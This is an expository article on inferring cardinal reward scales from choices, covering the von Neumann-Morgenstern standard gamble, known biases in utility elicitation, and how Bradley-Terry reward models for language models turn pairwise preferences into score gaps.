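# Recovering Reward Scales from Indifference Between Gambles, Compared with Learned Reward Models

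## What a reward scale is and what choices can say about it

A reward scale assigns numbers to outcomes so that both the order of the numbers and the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. Decision theorists use these scales to describe the preferences of an agent, meaning a person, organisation or machine that chooses between options. AI developers use them in training to score a system's behaviour and adjust the system towards behaviour that scores higher. In both fields the numbers often have to be inferred from choices, and the simplest choices show the order of the outcomes but not the sizes of the gaps.

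Suppose an agent choosing among three outcomes always picks A over B, B over C, and A over C. These choices rank the outcomes but don't determine how far B lies between C and A. Values of 100 for A, 80 for B and 0 for C would put B close to A, while values of 100, 10 and 0 would make B barely better than C. Both sets fit every choice the agent has made and would fit every later choice between sure outcomes, so more choices of this kind would not determine which set is right.

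A choice that involves risk can show which scale is right. Suppose the agent can have B for certain or a coin toss that gives A on heads and C on tails. Both scales put A at 100 and C at 0, so the toss is worth 50 on either one if the agent weighs each prize by its probability. The agent will choose B if B is worth 80 to it, and the toss if B is worth 10. If the coin is replaced by a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, the gamble is worth 100p. The two observers then predict opposite choices when p is between 0.1 and 0.8, and the same choice when p is outside that range.

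### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Numbers are ordinal if they give only a ranking, so any other numbers in the same order work equally well. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The values 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and milk describe this person, and so do 100, 0 and -8. Utility is the number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. Early in the twentieth century, a group of economists including Vilfredo Pareto held that utility could only be ordinal, because choices were the only secure evidence for it.

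Cardinal numbers also fix the ratios of differences. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 50, 68 and 86 degrees. Ratios of the temperatures themselves depend on the scale. 20 is twice 10, but 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as warm" has no meaning independent of the scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. This is a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with au + b, where a is greater than zero. The factor a changes the unit, and the constant b moves the zero point. Ratios of differences stay the same because b cancels when one value is subtracted from another, and a cancels when one difference is divided by another.

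The first observer could therefore double every value and subtract 50, which gives 150, 110 and -50. The gap between A and B is still a quarter of the gap between B and C, and B is still worth exactly as much as a lottery with a 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of C. No such transformation produces the second observer's scale, because one that leaves 100 and 0 unchanged must have a equal to 1 and b equal to 0, and so leaves 80 unchanged too. The observers therefore disagree about the agent, not about the choice of units.

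A cardinal scale still has no absolute level, and it does not allow comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two travellers who rank three holiday destinations the same way and would accept the same risks to get them. One may love the best destination while the other merely finds it the least bad of the three. An observer could not detect this difference from their choices, so anyone who pools several people's answers on one scale has to add an assumption about how their units compare.

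The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to maximize the total of a numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) relate this signal to utility. They start from an agent with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and define the reward for a step as the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. Reward in this sense is the same quantity as utility, counted one step at a time, so the rewards along a history add up to the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the starting point.

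### Why the sizes of the gaps matter

An agent that only chooses among sure outcomes, one decision at a time, can find the best option from a ranking alone. It doesn't need to know how much the outcomes differ in reward.

Uncertainty changes this, because the value of a risky option is an average, and averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless. In the Encyclopedia entry's example, one prospect leads with equal chances to outcomes with ordinal values 2 and 4, and another to outcomes with values 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first prospect ranks higher. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers are just as legitimate, but the averages become 3 and 5 and the second prospect now ranks higher. The option with the highest average therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Cardinal numbers avoid this problem. Since probabilities add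 up to one, changing u to au + b, with a > 0, turns every average into a times the old average plus b, which keeps the options in the same order.

Trade-offs between goals raise the same difficulty even when no chance is involved. Consider a policy that would improve one situation from B to A and worsen another from B to C, where A is 100, C is 0, and values add across the two situations. The policy gains 20 and loses 80 if B is 80, but gains 90 and loses 10 if B is 10. The ranking of A, B and C is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether the policy is worth adopting.

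Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example from training language models on human preferences. One candidate model removes a dangerous error from a piece of medical advice, and another gives slightly better answers to two other questions. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. But if the medical fix is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better. A record of only which answer was better leaves out the size of each improvement.

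### What data can fix and what they leave open

Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data, given the assumptions, would determine it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the common definition for statistical models with parameters: a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of data. The observers cannot identify B's position from choices among sure outcomes, because 80 and 10 produce exactly the same choices. However many of these choices they collect, they would still need another kind of data or a further assumption.

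Identification also comes in degrees. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) say that a source of data determines a reward function "up to" a set of transformations, meaning changes to the rewards that would leave the data the same. Choices among sure outcomes determine the agent's values up to any change that keeps their order. Under assumptions that the next section sets out, choices among lotteries determine the values up to a positive affine transformation, which leaves only the unit and the zero point undetermined.

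Some of this remaining ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that it matters only if reward functions that fit the data give different answers in the intended use. The scales 100, 80, 0 and 100, 10, 0 predict the same choices among certain outcomes, but they can rank lotteries differently, which matters to someone choosing lotteries on the agent's behalf.

Two kinds of evidence can narrow the ambiguity. One is the risk an agent will accept, and the other is how consistently it chooses.

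### Evidence from risk

A gamble is a prospect whose outcomes depend on uncertain events, whether or not those events have stated probabilities. A lottery is a gamble whose outcomes do have stated probabilities, for instance $100 with probability 0.5, $300 with probability 0.3 and $200 otherwise. *Preference*, an earlier version of a chapter in the textbook, gives gambles the form "A if X, B if not X". Eating a wild mushroom is a gamble of this form, with death if the mushroom is poisonous and a good meal if it is not, but it is not a lottery because neither outcome has a stated probability.

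Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to use such prospects to place outcomes on a scale. The observer looks for an indifference judgement, the finding that the agent regards two options as equally good, usually by adjusting one option until the agent's preference switches. Suppose the observer sets C at 0 and A at 100, which is a convention, like the choice of freezing and boiling water for the Celsius scale. If the agent prefers B to an even chance of A or C, then B lies above 50. If it prefers the lottery when the chance of A is 0.9, B lies below 90. If it prefers B when the chance is 0.7, B lies above 70. If the switch comes at 0.8, B lies at 80, four fifths of the way from C to A. Once the observer has fixed the values of A and C, the agent's choices determine the value of B.

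It may seem odd that a preference between two options can carry information about distances, and Bowling and colleagues spell out the algebra. Suppose that w is better than x by exactly as much as y is better than z:

u(w) - u(x) = u(y) - u(z)

Move the subtracted terms across and halve both sides:

½u(w) + ½u(z) = ½u(y) + ½u(x)

Each side is now the value of a coin toss. So if the gaps are equal, the agent is indifferent between an even chance of w or z and an even chance of y or x. If w is A, x and y are both B, and z is C, the second toss gives B either way. The agent's first answer, keeping B instead of tossing for A or C, already showed that the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A.

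This method assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities as the observer. The agent acts on its own probabilities, which may differ from both the stated ones and the actual frequencies. Suppose the observer describes a coin as fair, the agent thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of bringing A, and the agent is indifferent between the toss and B. The observer records a value of 50 for B, but B is worth 80 to the agent. Even if the coin is fair, the observer's figure is wrong, because the agent chose using its own probability. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) reports that Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who worked on utility measurement in the 1950s, considered the assumption that people's own probabilities match the objective ones very dubious.

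Baccelli and Mongin have a more basic reservation. An agent that turns down the coin toss may value B nearly as much as A, or it may dislike taking chances. The lottery method combines both in a single number, and in their view the gaps between these numbers express attitudes to risk unless further assumptions tie them to strength of preference. This does little harm when the numbers are used to predict or guide choices under uncertainty, because that use doesn't depend on which explanation is correct. It matters more when someone reads a gap as a measure of how much the agent cares.

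Baccelli and Mongin prefer a method without any risk for that reading. Suppes and Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer and may trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. In choosing a trade, she directly compares the gap in value between the toaster and the waffle iron with the gap between the waxer and the blender. The idea has had little use, and Suppes himself never tested it.

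### Evidence from consistency

Real agents do not always give the same answer to the same question. This variation, called choice noise, can arise within one judge or between several. It complicates the lottery method by blurring the point at which preference switches, but it can also help measure how far apart options are in utility. If an agent picks A over B 60 times in a hundred and B over C 99 times in a hundred, a natural guess is that the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) treats choosing the worse option as an error whose probability falls as the difference in utility grows.

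The general form goes back to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. The chance of choosing x over y equals F(u(x) - u(y)), where F is an increasing function. If we know only that F is increasing, we can tell from the choice frequencies which of two gaps is larger, but not by how much. To compare their sizes, we have to assume a specific shape for F. With the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, the usual choice for reward models, the 60 and 99 per cent above make the lower gap about 11 times the upper one. With the normal distribution, the factor is about 9. The choices involve no risk, so the agent's beliefs about the odds of a lottery do not matter, and the assumption about F replaces the earlier assumption about probabilities.

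The method also requires noisy choices. If an agent always picks A over B and B over C, its choices fit rewards of 100, 80 and 0 for A, B and C as well as they fit 100, 10 and 0. Near-certain choices cause nearly the same problem. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice. Judges would pick the better answer almost every time in both cases, so the two improvements would look about equally large from the choice frequencies.

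People may also waver between two options for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap in utility. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) separates this gap from the difficulty of comparing the options, which can depend on any of their features. Baccelli and Mongin retell an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly toward the pony, and between the pony and a fancy bicycle, leaning slightly toward the bicycle. But he chooses the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If his hesitation measured gaps in utility, the pony would be slightly above the ordinary bicycle and the fancy bicycle slightly above the pony, yet the fancy bicycle would be far above the ordinary one. That is inconsistent, because two small gaps cannot add up to a large one. The bicycles are easy to compare because they are alike in most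 respects, while the pony is hard to compare with either. Choice frequencies can therefore measure utility gaps only where the comparisons are about equally hard.

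## The standard gamble with known probabilities

The standard gamble is decision analysts' name for the lottery method of placing B between A and C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that it gives a consistent scale for all outcomes if the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Their proof assumes known probabilities, meaning that the agent's own probabilities match the stated ones.

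### The axioms and what they contribute

L ≿ M means that the agent regards lottery L as at least as good as lottery M, L ≻ M means that it prefers L, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with only one result. In the mixture αL + (1 - α)N, the agent plays L with probability α and N otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three prizes. If L has probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for the prizes, and N has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then the mixture with α = 0.6 has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

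The four axioms apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: L ≿ M or M ≿ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αL + (1 - α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1 - β)N.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then αL + (1 - α)N ≻ αM + (1 - α)N for every α above 0 and up to 1, and likewise with ~ in place of ≻.

Completeness guarantees an answer whenever the observer offers a choice between B and a lottery. Transitivity lets the observer rank the options from those answers. Maurice, a character in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going to the mountains. But between home and the mountains he picks the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. No numbers can represent his preferences, since home would have to score above Rome, Rome above the mountains,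 and the mountains above home.

Because the agent prefers A to C, independence requires it to prefer whichever lottery between them has the higher chance of A. For example, a lottery with a 0.9 chance of A and a 0.1 chance of C differs from one with a 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of C in only one tenth of the probability, which goes to A in the first and C in the second. The agent therefore prefers the first. So if the observer raises the chance of A step by step, the agent can switch from B to the lottery only once.

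Continuity ensures that a switching point exists. Without it, an agent could prefer A to B but refuse any chance of C, however small, to get A. Some people may have this preference when C is death and A and B are sums of money. For such an agent, no probability below 1 makes the lottery as good as B, so the search never finds a point of indifference. Continuity also makes the agent indifferent at the switching point, because a strict preference there would persist after a small change in the probability.

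The strict preferences in the continuity axiom matter. Li, who checked a proof of the theorem with the proof assistant Lean 4, requires only that L be at least as good as M. This allows M to be L itself, in which case the agent must prefer some mixture of L and the worse lottery N to L. Independence forbids that preference, so only an agent indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both independence and Li's version of continuity.

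The textbook adds a fifth axiom, reduction, under which the agent cares about the final chance of each prize and not about the number of stages in the lottery. Li's version doesn't need this axiom because it defines a lottery as a list of final chances.

### From the axioms to a scale

With u(A) set at 1 and u(C) at 0, u(B) is simply the chance of A at which the agent switches, here 0.8.

Independence also lets the observer evaluate lotteries that the agent has never seen. Take one that gives A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.3. The agent is indifferent between B and a 0.8 chance of A, so it doesn't mind if the observer puts that lottery in B's place. The chance of A is now 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and C is the only other prize. The same replacement turns any lottery into a simple chance of A or C, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher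 chance of A. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = L(x₁)u(x₁) + L(x₂)u(x₂) + ...

Here L(x) is the probability that lottery L gives outcome x. The core of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

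The first answer cannot refute the theory, because any p would have been an acceptable value for u(B), but a second choice can. Suppose the observer offers the agent a choice between a lottery with equal chances of B and C and one with a 0.3 chance of A and a 0.7 chance of C. With u(B) = 0.8, the first lottery is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the second 0.3, so the agent should take the first. An agent with u(B) = 0.1 should take the second. For a stricter check, the observer can raise the chance of A until the agent switches, which should happen at 0.4. If the agent switches at 0.55 instead, no value of u(B) fits both answers, so either one answer was a mistake or the agent violates an axiom. Researchers have also tested language models for this kind of consistency.

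The method needs a small change for outcomes outside the range from C to A. If D is better than A, the observer looks for the probability r at which the agent is indifferent between A and a gamble that gives D with probability r and C otherwise. Then 1 = r × u(D), so u(D) = 1/r, which is 2 for an even chance. If E is worse than C, the observer looks for the probability q at which the agent is indifferent between C and a gamble that gives A with probability q and E otherwise. Then u(E) = -q/(1 - q), which is -1 for an even chance.

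The theorem also has a uniqueness clause: only the unit and the zero point remain free. Suppose that another function v also ranks lotteries correctly by their averages. The agent is indifferent between B and a lottery with a chance u(B) of A, so v must give them the same value:

v(B) = u(B)v(A) + (1 - u(B))v(C) = (v(A) - v(C))u(B) + v(C)

The same equation holds for every other outcome, so v = au + b, where a = v(A) - v(C) and b = v(C). The constant a is positive because the agent prefers A to C.

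### Finding the point of indifference

People find it hard to name the probability that would make them indifferent, but they can answer yes-or-no questions. The observer can start with p = 0.5 and halve the remaining range after every answer. An agent that switches at 0.8 keeps B at 0.5 and 0.75, then takes the lottery at 0.875 and 0.8125. Seven answers narrow the range to less than 0.01. However, the search cannot correct a mistaken answer. If the agent takes the lottery at 0.75 by mistake, all later questions fall between 0.5 and 0.75, and the observer arrives at a value close to 0.75.

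In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe call this the probability-equivalent method, because the outcomes stay fixed and the probability varies. In the certainty-equivalent method, the observer fixes the lottery and varies the sure outcome until the agent is indifferent. This requires outcomes that can be varied in small steps, such as money or years of life. If the agent is indifferent between a sure outcome y and a lottery that gives x with probability p and z otherwise, then u(y) = p × u(x) + (1 - p) × u(z).

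Analysts often use only even chances, so that the patient never has to think about any other probability. Suppose immediate death has utility 0 and 80 years in perfect health has utility 1. If a patient finds 30 years for certain as good as an even chance of 80 years or death, then 30 years has utility 0.5. If the patient then finds 50 years for certain as good as an even chance of 30 or 80 years, then 50 years has utility 0.75. Each further question halves another interval of the utility scale.

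### Strength of desire or attitude to risk

Baccelli and Mongin's doubt about whether the number measures strength of desire or attitude to risk goes back to a dispute among economists in the 1950s. In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg compared the number with the older idea of utility as a quantity of satisfaction. Under the older idea, a person judges by introspection whether the step from C to B feels larger than the step from B to A, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's number comes from choices under risk. Ellsberg argued that these are different operations and need not give the same scale, even if each leaves only the scale's unit and zero point arbitrary. William Baumol argued similarly in 1958 that the number serves to predict how a person ranks lotteries, and that calling it cardinal invites people to read a measure of feeling into it.

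Suppose that the agent's felt values for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, so B feels halfway between C and A. The agent is cautious and ranks lotteries by the expected value of g(v), where v is the felt value and g is a curve with g(0) = 0, g(0.5) = 0.8 and g(1) = 1. This agent satisfies all four axioms, and the standard gamble puts B at 0.8. A second agent has felt values of 1, 0.8 and 0 and ranks lotteries by expected felt value. The two agents make the same choices among all lotteries over A, B and C, so the observer cannot tell them apart.

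John Harsanyi, an economist who built a theory of social welfare on these utilities, defended the other reading. He argued that people accept poor odds for a prize because it matters a lot to them, so the odds they accept show how much they care. A defender of this view can say that independence already excludes a taste or distaste for gambling as such, and that any anxiety about the result belongs in the description of the outcome. The textbook gives this view some support. If a sense of duty gets someone out of bed, it was stronger than the wish to stay there, and what a person is prepared to do is a natural standard for comparing motives.

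The axioms alone support Ellsberg and Baumol, since the cautious agent satisfies them. Reading the number as strength of desire requires the further premise that a rational agent weighs felt values only by their probabilities. In its argument for expected utility, the textbook lists a premise of this kind separately: that the function recovered from the lotteries is the agent's true utility function.

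The premise can change a decision even when nobody takes a risk. If two people resemble the cautious agent, a policy that moves one from B to A and the other from B to C leaves their total felt value unchanged but lowers their total standard-gamble utility by 0.6.

Wakker and Deneffe point out that when people rate outcomes from 0 to 100, their ratings may be a nonlinear function of the utilities that predict their risky choices, even if they obey expected utility. They also found that people were more risk-averse about years of life than about money, but the utility curves for the two had similar shapes when measured with a method that doesn't depend on the value of the probabilities. Standard gambles may therefore partly measure how people treat probabilities rather than how they value the outcomes.

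### When versions of the method disagree

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that show how. The first is between 1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people choose the certain million in the first and the chance of 5 million in the second.

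If nothing has utility 0, 5 million has utility 1, and 1 million has utility x, the first choice implies x > 0.10 + 0.89x, so x is above 10/11. The second implies 0.10 > 0.11x, so x is below 10/11. The two choices differ only in an outcome that both options share with 89 per cent probability, which is 1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, and independence requires the agent to ignore this shared outcome.

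An agent that violates independence can give different answers to different versions of the standard gamble without making a mistake. For example, an agent might assign fixed values to sums of money, with 0 for nothing and 1 for the top prize, but square the probability of winning the better of two prizes, so that an even chance counts as 0.25. The observer first asks which sum is as good as an even chance of the top prize or nothing. The agent names a sum that it values at 0.25, and the observer records 0.5 for it. The observer then asks which sum is as good as an even chance of the top prize or the first sum. The agent values this lottery at 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375, and the observer records 0.75 for the sum the agent names.

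The observer then switches to the probability-equivalent method and asks what chance of the top prize the agent considers as good as the second sum. The agent answers 0.66, the chance whose square is 0.4375. The same sum therefore has a value of 0.75 on one scale and 0.66 on the other. This agent would still pass the earlier check, in which the observer halved the chance of B and expected a switch at 0.4. Halving the chances on both sides divides both squares by four, which leaves the agent's preference unchanged, so passing one check is weak evidence that an agent satisfies independence.

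Health researchers have found a similar gap between two methods that should give the same values if independence holds. Some researchers place an injury on the scale with a single gamble between normal health and death. Others chain two gambles, first comparing the injury with a gamble between normal health and a worse injury, then placing the worse injury with a gamble between normal health and death. Morrison (1998), in *The Endowment Effect and Expected Utility*, reports that the chained values are higher in several studies.

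The two basic methods also disagree. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) asked the same people a question in one form and later in the other. Suppose someone regards $90 as equal to an even chance of $200 or nothing. Later the experimenter fixes the $90 and asks what chance of $200 would be as good. A consistent person answers one half. Even the agent that squares probabilities would give this answer, because both questions compare the same two options. Violations of independence therefore cannot explain a mismatch.

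Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, covering gains and losses and both orders of the questions, and found serious inconsistencies in all of them. Morrison reports that each of four groups answered four pairs of questions, and that in 14 of the 16 cases people were significantly less risk-averse when they named a sure amount than when they named a probability. In the example, people naming a probability would tend to ask for more than an even chance, so the $90 would have a utility of 0.5 by the first method and perhaps 0.6 by the second.

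Hershey and Schoemaker found that random error can bias a utility curve, but not in the pattern they observed. They favour explaining the pattern by a shift in the reference point. When the sure amount is fixed, people treat it as already theirs and see the gamble as a chance of gaining or losing relative to it, which makes them more cautious. Morrison favours a closely related explanation, that people demand a premium to give up the option they start with, which is the lottery in one form of the question and the sure amount in the other. Hershey and Schoemaker had rejected that idea because it matched neither the size nor the pattern of the effects. Morrison replies that all 16 results went in the direction it predicts, 14 of them significantly.

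The disagreement appears in more than one experiment. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1982) had already found more risk-seeking with certainty equivalents, and Johnson and Schkade (1989), in *Bias in Utility Assessments*, used both methods and found sizable, systematic bias. An analyst who reports a person's utility for $90 should therefore also report how the question was asked.

### Estimating utility and error together

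Random slips call for a different remedy. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's choices between lotteries are consistent only about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Instead of searching for a single switching point, they collect many choices between pairs of lotteries and estimate the utility function and the amount of error together. They assume that the agent adds a random error to the expected utility of each lottery and picks the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, then

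P(L chosen over M) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(EU(L) - EU(M)) / σ))

where σ is the size of the error. This is the Bradley-Terry model with expected utilities as the scores. If B is worth 0.8 and σ is 0.1, the agent takes a 0.8 chance of A over B half the time, a 0.9 chance 73 per cent of the time and a 0.5 chance 5 per cent of the time.

With sure outcomes, the ratio of two gaps depends on the assumed shape of the curve. When the agent chooses between a sure outcome and a lottery with known probabilities, the observer can instead look for the probability at which the agent chooses each option half the time. That probability gives u(B) under any curve that is symmetric between the two options, including the logistic and the normal.

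Doubling both u and σ leaves every choice probability the same, so the choices determine only the ratio u/σ. Chen and Liu separate the two by convention, setting the utility of the lowest amount at 0 and that of the highest at 1. They then look for the u and σ that make the recorded choices most probable (maximum likelihood). They also require utility to rise with the amount of money, to flatten as the amount grows, and to stay below a maximum slope. Flattening means aversion to risk, so the fitted curve cannot describe a person who seeks risk. Working with u/σ makes the problem convex, so standard software can find the best fit reliably.

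Chen and Liu prove that the estimates approach the truth as the number of choices grows, as long as the lotteries are varied enough. With K choices and N different amounts of money, the error at those amounts shrinks in proportion to the square root of N/K. Without enough variety, the error may never reach zero, even if the same questions are asked many more times.

They tested the method on a simulated agent with known utilities for amounts up to $100,000. When they estimated σ from the data, the errors fell towards zero as the number of choices rose from 50 to 5,000. When they fixed σ at 1 or 100 instead of the true value of 10, adding more choices hardly reduced the errors. Requiring the utility curve to rise and flatten reduced the number of choices needed.

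The simulated agent, however, chooses almost at random. Its utilities run from 0 to 1, so with σ at 10 it would choose $100,000 over nothing only 52.5 per cent of the time. In one sample choice, it prefers a 45 per cent chance of $3,800 to a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of at least $42,500. With 200 amounts and 1,000 choices, the largest error in u/σ averaged 0.154 for well-designed sets of lotteries and 0.236 for poorly designed ones. The true values of u/σ lie between 0 and 0.1, so even the smaller error exceeds the whole range. The estimates converge, but 1,000 choices are far too few to place 200 amounts on a scale.

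A person who is consistent 80 per cent of the time would reveal much more with each answer. The simulated agent also differs from people in that it obeys the axioms apart from random errors, which do not depend on the lotteries. The gap that Hershey and Schoemaker found goes in one direction, so collecting more answers to the same kind of question would not average it away.

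## Reward models trained on pairwise preferences

Developers of AI systems usually infer rewards without lotteries. They show a judge two answers, ask which is better, and use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The judge never states how much better one answer is, so the sizes of the gaps between scores come from an assumption about how often judges pick the worse answer.

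### From choices to scores

For a language model, the process starts with a prompt x, to which the model writes two answers. A judge, either a person or another AI model, picks one. The developer repeats this for thousands of prompts and trains a neural network to produce a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the judge picks y over z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(x, y) - r(x, z))))

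A gap of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. The likelihood of a set of scores is the product of these chances over all the choices the judges made. Training adjusts the network to maximize this product, or in practice its logarithm.

Each choice pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to one minus the chance that the network gave to that choice. A choice the network already predicted with confidence therefore changes little. Suppose judges compare A and B many times and pick A in a fraction p of the cases. The opposing pushes balance when the predicted chance equals p, so the fitted gap is

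r(A) - r(B) = ln(p / (1 - p))

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers with higher scores.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this approach to modern neural networks. They used people's comparisons of short video clips to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They chose comparisons over absolute scores because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. When a judge called two clips equally good, they counted half a choice for each, which pulls the gap between the clips' predicted rewards towards zero. They dropped pairs that the judge could not compare.

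Judges comparing language models' answers now often grade how much better one answer is. Lambert's lecture on current practice, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, describes scales with five or eight points, on which a judge can call one answer slightly or much better. Almost everyone still reduces the grades to a winner and a loser before fitting the Bradley-Terry model, so slight and strong preferences count the same. Some developers do use the grades, for example by requiring a larger gap for a stronger preference or by giving strong preferences more weight. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls these methods heuristics and proposes ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. On new data, its predictions fall within one grade of the judge's answer about 85 per cent of the time. The grades are still ordinal, so the method also needs an assumption about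 noise to turn them into distances.

The formula for the fitted gap requires a frequency, and most datasets don't contain one. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers give only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. The network can manage with fewer because it gives similar answers similar scores, so a choice about one pair also affects the scores of others. The frequency behind a fitted gap is therefore an average over pairs that the network treats as alike.

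### Gaps measured in choice noise

Suppose a judge picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time. Under a logistic model, each reward gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so B is at 0.5 on a scale with C at 0 and A at 1. Any other curve would also turn equal frequencies into equal gaps, so this result doesn't depend on the logistic curve. However, a standard gamble with the same judge may put B at 0.8.

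The cautious agent from the previous section can behave this way. Its felt values for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, but its standard-gamble value for B is 0.8. Suppose it misjudges the difference in felt value between two sure outcomes by a random amount drawn from a logistic distribution with a spread σ of 0.5. Each gap of 0.5 is then one σ wide, which gives the two frequencies of 73 per cent. The agent also picks A over C 88 per cent of the time, as the fitted scores predict. The reward model fits every choice frequency perfectly but still gets lotteries wrong, ranking a 0.6 chance of A above B when the agent would keep B.

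Uneven noise can produce the same mismatch. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 for A, B and C might find A and B easy to compare (σ = 0.2) but B and C hard to compare (σ = 0.8). Both gaps are again one σ wide, so the agent picks the better option 73 per cent of the time in each comparison. The reward model treats the difficulty of comparing B with C as evidence that they are close in value. Savage's example of the pony and the bicycles illustrates this mistake.

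The two scales agree if choices between sure outcomes depend on the same utility u as choices between lotteries, and if the choices between sure outcomes have the logistic noise that Chen and Liu assume, with the same spread σ for every pair. The fitted score is then u/σ plus a constant, which is a positive affine transformation of u. For example, if u is 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, and σ is 0.2, the agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 98 per cent of the time. The fitted gaps are 1 between A and B and 4 between B and C, so B is also at 0.8 on the fitted scale when C is set to 0 and A to 1.

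Comparisons between sure outcomes can test only part of this condition. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, here 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1. Many agents with uneven noise would fail this test, but the cautious agent passes it, so the observer would have to offer that agent a lottery to detect the mismatch.

Lambert argues that training on human feedback relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify a single reward number, even though the theorem's axioms essentially don't hold for human judges. Their preferences drift, depend on how a question is framed and can be intransitive. Two of the axioms, continuity and independence, concern mixtures of outcomes, so ordinary preference data could not show whether judges satisfy them.

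### Unanimous choices

If every judge picks A over B, then p is 1 and the reward gap that matches their choices, ln(p / (1 - p)), is infinite. Raising the gap from 5 to 10 raises the predicted chance of A from 99.3 to 99.995 per cent, and a still larger gap would fit better. If a dataset has only one choice per pair, p is 0 or 1 for every pair.

In practice, the gaps between scores stay finite. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the smoothness of neural networks, which cannot easily give very different scores to similar answers. Developers also limit the size of the network's weights. The gap between two answers' scores may therefore depend as much on these technical choices as on the judges.

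Smoothness can also provide information about gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated judges with known utilities and measured how well the fitted gaps correlated with the true ones. The correlation was clearly positive for the Bradley-Terry model across their datasets, including one in which the judges always picked the better item, so there was no choice noise to learn from. Their own method also used simulated response times, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger, and did better. It matched the Bradley-Terry model's results with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. The method ranks a judge's comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, so it resembles Suppes and Winet's direct comparison of gaps.

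Nearly unanimous choices also give poor estimates of the reward gap. A small error in the estimated chance p produces an error in the gap about 1/(p(1 - p)) times as large, a factor of 4 when p is 0.5 and 101 when p is 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

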